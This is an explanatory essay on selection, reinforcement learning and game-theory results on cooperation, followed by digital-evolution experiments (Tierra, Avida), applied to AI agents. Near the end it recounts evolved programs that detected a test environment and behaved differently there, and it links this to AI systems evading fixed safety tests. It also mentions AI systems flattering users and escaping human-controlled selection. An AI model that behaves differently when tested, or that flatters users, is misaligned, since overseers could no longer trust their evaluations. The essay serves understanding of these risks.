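# Selection, learning and the selfish-gene analogy: whether AI agents come to compete or cooperate

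## What "selfish gene" and "self-learning" mean

The selfish-gene analogy compares artificial intelligence (AI) systems with genes. Genes spread or disappear depending on how many copies of themselves they leave. Similarly, people or other programs copy some AI systems and discard others depending on how well they perform. The analogy applies most directly to AI agents, which are programs that take many actions of their own to complete a task, such as searching the web, writing code, or buying and selling. Suppose a thousand agents work in one market. Each learns from its results, and whoever runs them copies those that earn the most and deletes the rest. Nobody has told them to share, cheat or mislead customers. How will the agents tend to treat each other and the people they deal with?

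The debate uses two terms that are easy to misread. "Selfish" comes from evolutionary biology, which describes what happens to a population when some of its members leave more copies than others. "Self-learning" comes from machine learning research, which describes how rewards change the behaviour of a single system.

### The gene's-eye view

In the mid-twentieth century, many biologists explained animal behaviour by its benefit to the group or the species. George Williams, an American evolutionary biologist, criticised such explanations in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), and Richard Dawkins, a zoologist at Oxford, brought the criticism to general readers in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Ågren (2023) recounts in *Genes and organisms in the legacy of the modern synthesis* that Williams once told his wife he would rather leave biology than stay in a field that accepted group-benefit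 explanations.

Both authors asked what ultimately benefits from natural selection, and both ruled out the individual organism because it does not last. Williams's example was Socrates. He may have left many children, but the hemlock destroyed his body, and sexual reproduction had already shuffled his combination of genes. Only genes could persist, so selection could have a cumulative effect only on them. "Gene" here has the unusual meaning of any stretch of chromosome that survives the shuffling for enough generations for selection to act on it.

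Dawkins then generalised the idea beyond DNA. He defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) lists the three properties he required of it: longevity, fecundity and copy-fidelity. Longevity is a property of the information, not the molecule, since no strand of DNA lasts long. A vehicle is the body that houses replicators and through which they interact with the world. The usual vehicle is an organism, which dies while copies of its genes survive elsewhere.

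Replicators can't copy themselves without help. A strand of DNA needs the machinery of a cell. Similarly, copying an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network responds to its input, takes a computer, electricity and someone or something to start the process.

Not every biologist accepted the shift from organisms to genes. Ågren quotes Sewall Wright, one of the founders of mathematical population genetics, who called it a "false statement, backed by great prestige". In Wright's own models, selection acted on the whole organism. A similar objection applies to AI. A company that releases a model releases all its traits together, so a trait that nobody wanted can spread alongside traits that customers pay for.

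### An effect on copying, not a motive

In the evolutionary sense, a replicator is selfish if its effects tend to increase the number of its own copies at the expense of rival copies. This requires no intention or feeling. The philosopher Mary Midgley objected in *Gene-juggling* that genes can no more be selfish than atoms can be jealous. She was right about the ordinary meaning of "selfish", and Dawkins did not claim otherwise. In *The Selfish Gene* he wrote of genes as though they had plans, but in a later article, *Replicators and Vehicles*, he stated his literal view that "DNA is not 'for' anything."

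The word "selfish" can imply very little about a gene. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich say it is possible but gratuitous to describe a cocker spaniel's genes as manipulating breeders with floppy ears and soft fur in order to get themselves copied, because the breeders' preferences already explain the ears. They think the language of selfish replicators is useful mainly where no intelligent agent is doing the selecting.

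A selfish gene doesn't have to build a selfish animal. Strictly speaking, a gene competes only with its alleles, the alternative versions that could occupy the same place on the chromosome. The other genes in the body are part of its surroundings, like food or temperature. They are usually passed on through the same offspring, so a gene that harms the body usually harms its own chances too. Ågren notes that what raises an organism's fitness also raises the chances of each gene inside it most of the time. Other bodies also carry copies of a gene, so a bee that dies defending its hive can help to spread the genes behind its attack. Helping relatives and returning favours are the two best-known ways for selfish genes to produce generous animals.

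For AI, the word "selfish" therefore raises two separate questions. A habit of flattering users is selfish in the evolutionary sense if users come back for it and the maker therefore carries it over into the next model, even though the model has no wish to survive. Selfishness in something like the ordinary sense would require much more. Boudry and Friederich reserve it for a system that understands its own situation and has its continued existence as an unconditional goal, whatever its designers want. Evidence that a model flatters users is not evidence that it has such a goal.

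### When natural selection operates

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ in form and behaviour, individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents' contributions to future generations correlate with those of their offspring. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea.

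In 1985 Lewontin reworded his 1970 conditions for evolution by natural selection. In this version, which the later chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes, variation, heredity and differences in fitness are each necessary and together sufficient. Heredity now meant that offspring resemble their parents in their traits. In 1970 it had meant that offspring resemble their parents in reproductive success itself, which is too strict. If tall plants leave more seed than short ones in a wet year but not in the dry year that follows, tallness still spreads in the wet year, although the offspring of tall plants inherit no lasting advantage.

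These conditions are easy to apply to machines for two reasons. First, they require only that each generation resemble the one before, not that it be an exact copy, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Dawkins's replicators as a special case of Lewontin's scheme. A new AI model that resembles its predecessor because the same company reused its data and methods can therefore satisfy the condition of heredity. Second, the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so it can be a dog breeder, a shopper or a drought.

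The Price equation, which George Price worked out in the early 1970s, turns this into bookkeeping. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it for a population in which each type has a fitness *f*, its rate of reproduction. Let *z* be any trait that one can put a number on, and let a bar mark the population average. From one generation to the next, the average of the trait changes by

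Δz̄ = Cov(f / f̄, z) + Σ s (z′ − z)

where *s* is a type's share of the population after selection and z′ is the average value of the trait among that type's offspring. The first term is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness: a trait that goes with above-average reproduction becomes more common. The second term collects whatever happens to the trait on its way from parent to offspring, such as mutation in animals or retraining in AI systems.

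In a small example of the two terms, half of a population of AI systems carries a trait that promotes its own copying. The variable *z* is 1 for carriers and 0 for the rest. Carriers have a fitness of 1.2 and the others have a fitness of 1.0, so the average fitness is 1.1.

- Selection alone raises the carriers' share to 0.5 × 1.2 / 1.1, or 54.5%. The first term is +0.045.
- Now let retraining remove the trait from 10% of the carriers' successors. The second term is 0.545 × (0.9 − 1), or −0.055.
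- The sum is −0.009, and the share falls to 49.1%.

So a trait can have a clear advantage in copying and still become less common. If the same numbers hold generation after generation, the share in this example falls to 40% and stays there, because the advantage of carriers over the average grows as they become rarer. Retraining would eliminate the trait only if it removed it from at least one successor in six. Williams used a similar comparison to define a gene, in the evolutionary sense, as hereditary information for which the bias of selection is several or many times its rate of internal change. The trait here would hardly meet that definition, since its 20% advantage is only twice its 10% loss.

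When *z* is fitness itself and there is no mutation, average fitness rises by the variance in fitness divided by average fitness, so it can never fall. This is a version of what R. A. Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the example, average fitness rises from 1.1 to about 1.109 under selection alone, but with the retraining it falls to 1.098. Harris stresses that the theorem depends heavily on low mutation, which is a poor description of AI systems that engineers, or other AI systems, redesign from one version to the next.

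### Learning from reward

"Self-learning" is a loose term for systems that improve through experience rather than through instructions written by a programmer. The most relevant form here is reinforcement learning. An agent observes its situation, which might be a chessboard, a list of competitors' prices or a message from a user. Its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, assigns a probability to each available action. The agent takes one, the situation changes, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and each adjustment is a small change to its weights.

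Most algorithms aim to maximize the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. They multiply a reward *t* steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. The discount factor affects how agents treat each other. If γ is 0, later retaliation has no weight in what an agent learns to do now.

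In self-play, an agent learns by playing against or alongside copies or earlier versions of itself. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported in 1959 that his checkers program had learned to play better than he could, partly through games between two versions of itself. Self-play provides an opponent of about the right strength at every stage of training. It does not by itself make the copies cooperate, because the usual algorithm trains each copy only on its own reward and treats the other copy as part of the environment. Two identical policies can therefore learn to exploit each other.

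### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of such a conflict is the prisoner's dilemma. It is the best known of the social dilemmas, in which each party gains by acting for itself, but all do worse if everyone does so. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, without a binding agreement. The table gives the row player's payoff first, then the column player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
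|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does, but if both defect, they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Selection leads to the same outcome if players meet at random and their payoffs determine how many copies they leave. If half the population cooperates and half defects, a cooperator earns 1.5 on average and a defector 3, so only a third of the next generation cooperates. The average payoff drops from 2.25 to about 1.89, and it can keep falling even though selection favors the higher-earning type in every generation. Fisher's theorem does not prevent this, because it assumes that each type's fitness is fixed, and here a player's fitness depends on whom it meets.

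The result also depends on meetings being random. If each type met only its own kind, cooperators would get 3 and defectors 1, and cooperation would spread.

### What the designer still decides

An agent that learns to defect in this game does so without explicit programming, in that nobody wrote a line of code instructing it to defect. Its designers still influence what it learns. Samuel described his checkers program as starting with the rules of the game, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of board features that might matter. It then learned how much weight to give each feature. Designers of present-day agents supply much more, and four of their choices directly affect whether agents cooperate.

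The reward is the most obvious. Suppose the designer of the two players above rewards each with the sum of both payoffs. Each player then receives 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating is now the better choice whatever the other player does, so the dilemma disappears, although the underlying game is the same. Rewarding each agent for its own profit is also a design choice, even if it feels like the default.

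The environment determines whether agents meet again, recognise one another and can communicate. An agent also learns what works with the other players it has. Among players who always defect, cooperating earns nothing, so a learner will soon stop doing it. Finally, somebody chooses which versions of an agent to keep. A developer who trains twenty versions and releases the one with the highest individual score applies a different selection pressure from one who scores whole teams.

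Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, add a complication because they learn to predict enormous amounts of human text before reinforcement learning begins. That text contains many examples of both cooperation and cheating. The models' makers choose the text, but nobody has gone through it to decide which social habits to include.

### Three processes

The market of a thousand agents, then, can involve three different processes, and an argument that holds for one may fail for the others.

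In **selection among behaviours inside one learner**, reward makes some of an agent's actions more frequent at the expense of others. Behaviours vary, and the agent's own policy carries them forward, so the agent need not have offspring.

**Selection among AI systems by the people who build and buy them.** Developers decide which models to release and extend, and customers decide which to pay for. This is controlled breeding. Biologists most often distinguish domesticated from wild animals by who controls their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich argue that present AI systems are domesticated by that standard, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making varied copies of itself. They add that a domesticated system is not necessarily safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for being lethal.

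**Selection among systems that copy themselves.** If programs copied themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do, and the copies varied, those that were good at spreading would become common whether or not anyone liked them. This is blind selection, and biologists say that a system has "gone feral" when it passes from human control into blind selection. The process needs variation as well as copying. Most computer viruses have no source of variation, so Boudry and Friederich class them as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution.

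Humans can control selection without controlling variation. In the population Harris models, AI systems design their own successors, while humans decide which designs receive computing power.

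## How selfish replicators come to cooperate: results since 1964

Genes work together in a genome, cells work together in a body, and sterile worker ants raise their queen's offspring. Yet in the prisoner's dilemma, selection favours defectors. Since 1964, researchers have identified several conditions under which a selfish replicator leaves more copies of itself by cooperating.

### Why cooperators disappear from the one-shot game

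Suppose the members of a large population meet at random, play the prisoner's dilemma once and never see each other again. If a share *x* of them cooperates, a cooperator earns 3*x* on average and a defector earns 5*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 4*x*. Replicator dynamics is the standard equation for what happens next. Each type's share grows or shrinks at a percentage rate equal to the gap between its payoff and the population average. With two types this becomes

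dx/dt = x(1 − x)[3x − (1 + 4x)] = −x(1 − x)(1 + x)

The right-hand side is negative whenever both types are present, so cooperators decline from any starting share. In the earlier example, their share falls from a half to a third after one generation, 18% after two, 6% after three and 1% after four, when the average payoff is about 1.03. Some learning rules follow the same equation, with the probability of an action in place of the share of a type.

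When individuals meet at random, cooperators are no more likely than defectors to benefit from someone else's cooperation. Cooperation can evolve if something directs more of its benefits to other cooperators.

### Hamilton's rule

Family ties are one way to do this. The British biologist William Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, modelled animals whose behaviour affects their relatives' reproduction as well as their own. Selection in his model tends to increase what he called inclusive fitness, which counts an animal's effects on its relatives in proportion to the genes they share. Biologists usually state the result as Hamilton's rule: selection favours an act of help if

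rb > c

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *r* is their relatedness. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2 and first cousins 1/8. The mathematical biologist Martin Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, quotes an earlier remark by J. B. S. Haldane, who said he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins. At exactly those numbers, his genes would break even.

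The rule follows from a small change to the one-shot game. Suppose a cooperator gives up *c* so that its partner gains *b*. With probability *r* the partner is of the same type, and otherwise it is a random member of a population in which a share *x* cooperates. On average, a cooperator gains *rb* + (1 − *r*)*xb* − *c* and a defector gains (1 − *r*)*xb*. The difference is *rb* − *c*, whatever the value of *x*.

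Relatedness matters in this calculation only because it measures how much more likely than average the recipient is to carry the same replicator. Any two humans share most of their DNA, but this gives a gene for helping no advantage, because help to a random stranger benefits carriers of the gene no more than anyone else. A gene could also favour its own copies without any family tie. In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins imagined a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help others with green beards. A beard is easier to fake than common descent, however, and a mutant with the beard but not the helpfulness would receive help and give none.

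With the payoffs in the earlier table, defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, so *r* has two thresholds instead of one. Cooperators can spread when rare if *r* is above 1/3, but they take over completely only if it is above 1/2. Between these values the two types coexist.

Hamilton's reasoning also implies a limit on selfishness. An animal that takes food from its sister gains a meal, but because she shares many of its genes, her loss may reduce the spread of those genes more than the meal increases it. He described this effect as only a limited restraint on competition, and it disappears among unrelated animals.

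### Axelrod's tournaments

Unrelated animals also help each other, sometimes across species. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that such help can benefit the helper if the same individuals meet repeatedly and the recipient later returns the favour. This raises the question of how to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can respond to the other's earlier moves.

The American political scientist Robert Axelrod looked for an answer around 1980 by inviting people to submit computer programs that would play the game against each other. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. Every program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that cooperated at random half the time. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the table, and the highest average score won. The first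 tournament had 14 entries. The mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted the winner, tit for tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move.

Axelrod then held a second tournament, open to readers of computer hobbyist magazines as well as academics. Tit for tat won again in a field of 63 entries, many of them written by people who knew it had won the first time. Players also no longer knew how long a match would last. This matters because defecting is safe on a last move that both players can foresee. If both expect defection there, defecting on the second-to-last move is safe too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier move. The rules announced a 0.346% chance of the match ending after each move, although in practice Axelrod drew five match lengths in advance and used them for every pair.

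Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to being "nice" (it never defects first), quick to retaliate, forgiving, simple and free of envy. It is free of envy in the sense that it can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It wins tournaments by drawing or narrowly losing high-scoring matches, while aggressive programs lower each other's scores.

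To see what happens when successful strategies become more common, Axelrod ran a follow-up to his tournament in which each strategy's share of the next generation depended on its score against the current generation. *The evolution of cooperation* (1984) describes how a program called Harrington, the only one of the top fifteen that would defect first, initially spread by exploiting weak programs. As those died out, Harrington had fewer opponents to exploit and eventually died out too, while tit for tat kept growing.

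The same pattern appears in a population playing ten-round matches in which a third of the players always cooperate, a third always defect and a third play tit for tat.

| Generation | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 20% | 41% | 39% |
| 10 | 13% | 21% | 66% |
| 15 | 14% | 3% | 83% |

The defectors do well only while there are enough unconditional cooperators to exploit. They appeared to be winning after four generations, but their success did not last.

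### How likely another meeting must be

Axelrod and Hamilton (1981), in *The evolution of cooperation*, worked out when reciprocity can get started and when it can resist invasion. Let *w* be the probability that two players meet for another round, so that they play 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players earn 3 in each round, or 3/(1 − *w*) in total. A constant defector who meets tit for tat earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round. Tit for tat therefore resists constant defection if

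3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w)

which simplifies to *w* ≥ 1/2, or an average of two rounds.

An invader does better if it alternates between defecting and cooperating, because each cooperative move wins back tit for tat's cooperation. It earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − *w*²). Tit for tat resists this invader only if 3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5/(1 − *w*²), or *w* ≥ 2/3. Since tit for tat responds only to the previous move, no other strategy can exploit it better than these two, so 2/3 is the threshold for resisting every invader. Axelrod announced a *w* of 0.997 in his second tournament, far above this threshold.

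Cooperation is not guaranteed above the threshold, because a population of constant defectors is also stable. A lone tit-for-tat player among them loses 1 point in the first round of each match and never gets it back, but a small cluster of tit-for-tat players can invade if its members meet each other often enough. If *w* is 0.9, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each from a match, tit for tat earns 9 against a defector, and two defectors earn 10 each. The cluster can then invade if more than 1 in 21 of its members' matches are with each other. A cluster of defectors cannot invade a tit-for-tat population in the same way, because defectors gain nothing from meeting each other.

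### Mistakes

Tit for tat handles mistakes badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for the retaliation, and they take turns defecting until another accident. That accident can restore cooperation or leave both defecting. Over a long enough match with occasional errors, each earns an average of 2.25 per round, the same as two players would earn by tossing coins to choose their moves.

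Two later strategies recover better than tit for tat from accidental defections. Generous tit for tat sometimes cooperates after the other player has defected. Nowak gives the probability as 1 − *c*/*b*, where *c* is what the helper loses and *b* is what the recipient gains, so it is two-thirds if *c* is 1 and *b* is 3. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its previous move if that move did well and changes it otherwise. If both players use this strategy and one defects by accident, the other switches to defection, both do badly for one round, and both then return to cooperation. In Nowak's account, tit for tat is good at establishing cooperation among defectors, and win-stay, lose-shift is better at maintaining it afterwards.

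### Nowak's five rules

Nowak's 2006 review put kinship and reciprocity in a common framework with three other mechanisms. In each, a cooperator gives up fitness *c* to give someone else a fitness benefit *b*, and cooperation can evolve if *b*/*c* is high enough. The last column gives the condition for *b* = 3 and *c* = 1.

| Mechanism | What makes cooperation pay | Rule | If b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
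| Kin selection | The recipient shares the helper's genes, with relatedness *r* | *r* > *c*/*b* | *r* above 1/3: full siblings qualify, cousins do not |
| Direct reciprocity | The same two players meet again with probability *w* | *w* > *c*/*b* | *w* above 1/3, or more than 1.5 rounds on average |
| Indirect reciprocity | Others know a player's reputation with probability *q* | *q* > *c*/*b* | *q* above 1/3 |
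| Network reciprocity | Players interact only with *k* neighbours on average | *b*/*c* > *k* | *k* below 3: a ring qualifies, a square grid does not |
| Group selection | Groups of at most *n* members compete with one another, and there are *m* groups | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m* | *n*/*m* below 2: groups of up to 10 need more than five groups |

In each of the first three rules, the helper always gives something up and the benefit comes back with some probability. In kin selection it comes back to copies of the helper's genes, in direct reciprocity it comes back to the helper from the same partner, and in indirect reciprocity it comes back to the helper from strangers who have heard of its good conduct. Indirect reciprocity requires the most memory and communication, and Nowak thinks that only humans use it in its full complexity.

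The threshold for direct reciprocity is 1/3 here, rather than the 1/2 derived earlier, because the payoffs are different. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and cheating a cooperator gives the cheat 3. When *w* is above 1/3, cooperation can survive where it already exists. Nowak's stricter condition is that a single cooperator who appears among defectors has a better-than-chance prospect of its descendants taking over the whole population, which here requires *w* above 3/5. Between 1/3 and 3/5, cooperation is unlikely to establish itself from a single mutant.

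The other two rules depend more on the details of the model. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) derives the network rule for populations in which a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place. A cluster of cooperators can then expand at its edges. If an individual instead reproduces first and its offspring replaces a random neighbour, cooperators mostly displace each other and the advantage disappears.

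The group-selection rule uses the model in Traulsen and Nowak (2006), *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*. Individuals reproduce within their group. A group that grows large enough can split in two, and another group then dies out to make room. Defectors always outbreed cooperators inside a mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often. Cooperation spreads only if competition between groups outweighs competition within them, so the model does not revive the older idea, which Williams attacked, that animals simply act for the good of the group. Nowak's formula also assumes that groups split rarely and that payoffs affect reproduction only slightly.

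### Extortion and generosity

Until 2012, most of the best-known strategies for the repeated game were fair or forgiving. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, then showed that a player can force an unequal division. Their strategies remember only the previous round and choose the probability of cooperating after each of its four possible outcomes. With the right probabilities, a player X can fix a linear relation between the two long-run average scores, whatever the opponent Y does. An extortionate strategy fixes the relation

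s(X) − 1 = χ[s(Y) − 1]

where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection and χ is the extortion factor. If χ is 3, X gains three times as much above 1 as Y does.

In one strategy that enforces a factor of 3, X cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only Y defects, 7/26 after only X defects, and never after mutual defection. Y can raise its own score only by cooperating more, which raises X's score three times as fast. Y's best reply is to cooperate every time, which gives X a score of 3.73 and Y a score of 1.91. If Y adjusts its behaviour step by step to increase its own score, it ends up rewarding the player that exploits it. Y can push for better terms only by refusing to cooperate and accepting a lower score, in the hope that X will notice and change its strategy.

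Extortion works on people too, at least under some conditions. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory games in which people played against computer programs. When the games were long and the players knew they faced a computer, extortion scored higher than generosity. More than half of the extortionate programs scored higher than they would have through mutual cooperation.

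The "evolutionary opponent" in Press and Dyson's title is a single player that adapts to another player whose strategy is fixed. In a population, by contrast, a strategy that spreads plays against itself more and more often. When two extortioners with a factor of 3 meet, each tries to gain three times as much as the other. Both can succeed only if neither gains anything, so both get 1. An extortioner also gets only 1 against tit for tat, which forces the two scores to be equal.

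Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied generous strategies, the opposite members of the same family. When scores fall below the payoff for mutual cooperation, the generous player bears the larger share of the shortfall. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, mutual cooperation gives each player 2. A generous player might ensure that whenever the other's defection lowers its own score by 1, the other's score falls by 0.6. The defector then scores 1.4 to the generous player's 1, but would have scored 2 by cooperating.

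In simulated populations of 100 players, selection replaced the initial extortionate strategies with generous ones. When Stewart and Plotkin allowed every strategy based only on the previous round, populations spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as expected by chance. However, in a population of 100, another strategy can displace a generous one if the generous player's opponent loses less than about half as much as the generous player does.

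In very small populations, the result was reversed and extortion flourished. With only two players, each player's opponent is also its only competitor, so beating the opponent matters more than earning a high score. The same happens when players receive a bonus for finishing ahead, as in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*. Stewart and Plotkin soon qualified their own finding. According to Penn Arts & Sciences' *Biologists Find Evolution Favors Strategic Cooperation and Selfishness*, they found that selfish strategies can be more successful even in large populations if the available payoffs also vary.

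### How far the winner depends on the field

No strategy can be best against every opponent. The best reply to an opponent that always cooperates is to defect from the first move, but if the opponent never forgives a defection, doing so ends its cooperation for the rest of the match. A player can't tell these opponents apart before its first move. Tournament results therefore depend partly on which strategies entered.

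Knight and colleagues measured how much this mattered in Axelrod's second tournament by recovering the surviving code of all 63 programs and rerunning the tournament 25,000 times with different random numbers. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen won another 31%. Borufsen's program plays much like tit for tat, but it is designed to escape from cycles of retaliation and checks every 25 moves whether its opponent seems random or hostile. Axelrod ran his tournament only once, so a different program could easily have won.

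The mix of entrants also suited tit for tat. The programs cooperated 75% of the time, partly because many entrants had designed them to get along with the previous winner. When each move had a 1% chance of flipping by accident, cooperation fell to 65% and Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit for tat. In a tournament of 272 strategies, most of them newer, Borufsen's program came 16th, the best result of any original entry. Most of the top places went to strategies that researchers had trained by automated search instead of writing by hand. These cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones, which Axelrod had advised against.

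*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) reports 45,600 tournaments between random sets of 3 to 195 strategies. The tournaments were of four types, with or without accidental moves and with fixed or uncertain match lengths. No strategy did well in all of them, and plain tit for tat did not make the top fifteen in any type. Trained strategies dominated the standard tournaments, although this is less impressive because their makers had trained them against many of the same opponents. In tournaments with uncertain and often short matches, some winners defected far more than the average player. Where matches were long or free of errors, not defecting first was still an advantage.

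Glynatsi and colleagues revised Axelrod's advice. In their version, a good strategy can be clever and a little envious. It should retaliate more readily in short matches and forgive more readily when mistakes are common. It should also cooperate about as much as the other players do, so cooperative strategies can succeed in one population and aggressive ones in another.

Selection therefore has no general tendency towards cooperation or conflict. The outcome depends on whether the same parties meet again, whether they can recognise each other or learn each other's reputations, who interacts and competes with whom, and how closely they are related. These conditions don't always benefit everyone. Repeated meetings make extortion possible as well as reciprocity. Recognition can also help extortioners. *The Art of War* cites work by Adami and Hintze in which strategies of Press and Dyson's type,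 normally unstable in a population, become effective if they can identify their opponents and treat their own kind differently. Shared descent can make animals generous to relatives and indifferent to everyone else. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, cooperative groups spread by replacing other groups.

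## Programs that copy themselves: from Tierra in 1991 to language models in 2026

In Axelrod's simulated generations, his software copied the strategies. Since around 1990, biologists and computer scientists have also built simulated worlds in which the programs do the copying. A program spreads only if some code in that world copies it. People still write the rules of these worlds, but they don't rank the programs or choose which ones spread.

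### Tierra

Living things use energy to organise matter. Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, thought that programs could similarly use processor time to organise memory, and that they would evolve if they had to compete for both. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, the simulated computer he built to test this. Its memory had room for 60,000 instructions, the elementary steps that make up a program. Ray started with one hand-written program of 80 instructions, whose only function was to copy itself. It located its beginning and end, subtracted one from the other to find its length, reserved a free block of memory that long and copied itself into the block one instruction at a time. The copy then ran independently.

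Each program received a short slice of processor time in turn. When programs filled about 80% of the memory, a routine that Ray called the reaper began deleting them, generally the oldest first, though programs that made errors moved up the queue. Tierra also mutated programs by flipping bits at random, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

In ordinary machine code, almost any random change breaks a program. Thomas Ray therefore designed a language of only 32 instructions for Tierra, in which a program finds a piece of code by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern instead of going to a numbered address. Tierra's programs could not run outside the simulated computer, so they could not evolve into computer viruses.

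Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. In the ancestor, the pattern that marks the copying routine differs by one bit from the pattern that marks the end of the program. A mutation in that bit produced a program that measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those 45, leaving out the copying routine. Its offspring could not reproduce alone. But Tierra let programs run each other's code, though not overwrite it, so these parasites could reproduce by finding and running a neighbour's copying routine.

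| Length | Type | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Ancestor | Ran its own copying routine |
| 45 | Parasite | Ran a neighbour's copying routine |
| 79 | Resistant host | Ran its own routine, and the 45-instruction parasite soon died out around it |
| 51 | Later parasite | Coexisted with the resistant host |
| 80 | Hyper-parasite | Ran its own routine and took over the processor time of parasites that used it |
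| 61 | Social program | Copied itself only next to others like it |
| 27 | Cheat | Sat between two social programs and intercepted control as it passed from one to the other |

The parasites harmed their hosts only by competing with them for space. When hosts became scarce, most parasites could not reach a copying routine and died, and the hosts recovered. The hyper-parasites ended this cycle. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's, so from then on the parasite's processor time produced hyper-parasites.

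After the parasites died out, most of the remaining programs were close relatives, and Ray thought that this relatedness allowed the social programs to evolve. The social programs had saved space by shortening their patterns, and they relied on a similar neighbour to direct control back to the right place. This was cooperation only in a weak sense, since the neighbour lost nothing when another program used its code. Cheats still invaded, as they do in models where helping puts the helper at a disadvantage.

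According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest program that could still copy itself had 22 instructions and did so almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Short programs had this advantage partly because Ray gave every program the same slice of time, so a shorter one finished more copies. When he made the slices proportional to length, populations stayed near 80 instructions for at least 178 million steps and then shifted abruptly to lengths of 400 to 800. In one run that favoured large programs, they grew beyond 23,000 instructions. Nobody programmed the parasites, but Ray's rules influenced which kinds of program could succeed.

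### Avida

Programs in Tierra gained nothing from any activity except copying. In Avida, a later platform, they can also gain processor time by doing calculations. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how complicated abilities evolve. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but not perform any logical operation. A program that performed one of nine such operations ran faster. The easiest doubled its speed, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 bits and marks every position where they agree. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

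EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers also rewarded simpler operations. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50, although those populations produced more variants on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). When they withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler operations, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations, so no particular intermediate reward was necessary.

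In one population, the mutation just before EQU appeared had cut its carrier's fitness by more than half, but the first program that could perform EQU lost that ability when the researchers undid the mutation. Lenski and colleagues chose which calculations to reward, but not which programs survived or how they would perform the calculations.

Selection can also favour programs that pass a test without having the property the test is meant to measure. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, collects many cases. One came from Charles Ofria, a co-author of the Avida experiment, who wanted to study how self-copying programs cope with high mutation rates. To keep faster copying from confusing the results, his system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster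 than its parent. This should have stopped copying rates from rising, but after staying level for a while they rose again.

Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs and to copy quickly otherwise. He then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, which slowed the rise in copying rates but did not stop it. The programs now randomly performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so one that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

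The test removed the fast copiers it detected and left the ones it missed, even though nothing in these programs represented the test or its purpose. The same could happen to AI systems if their makers repeatedly discard those that fail a fixed safety test.

### Self-copying programs from random code

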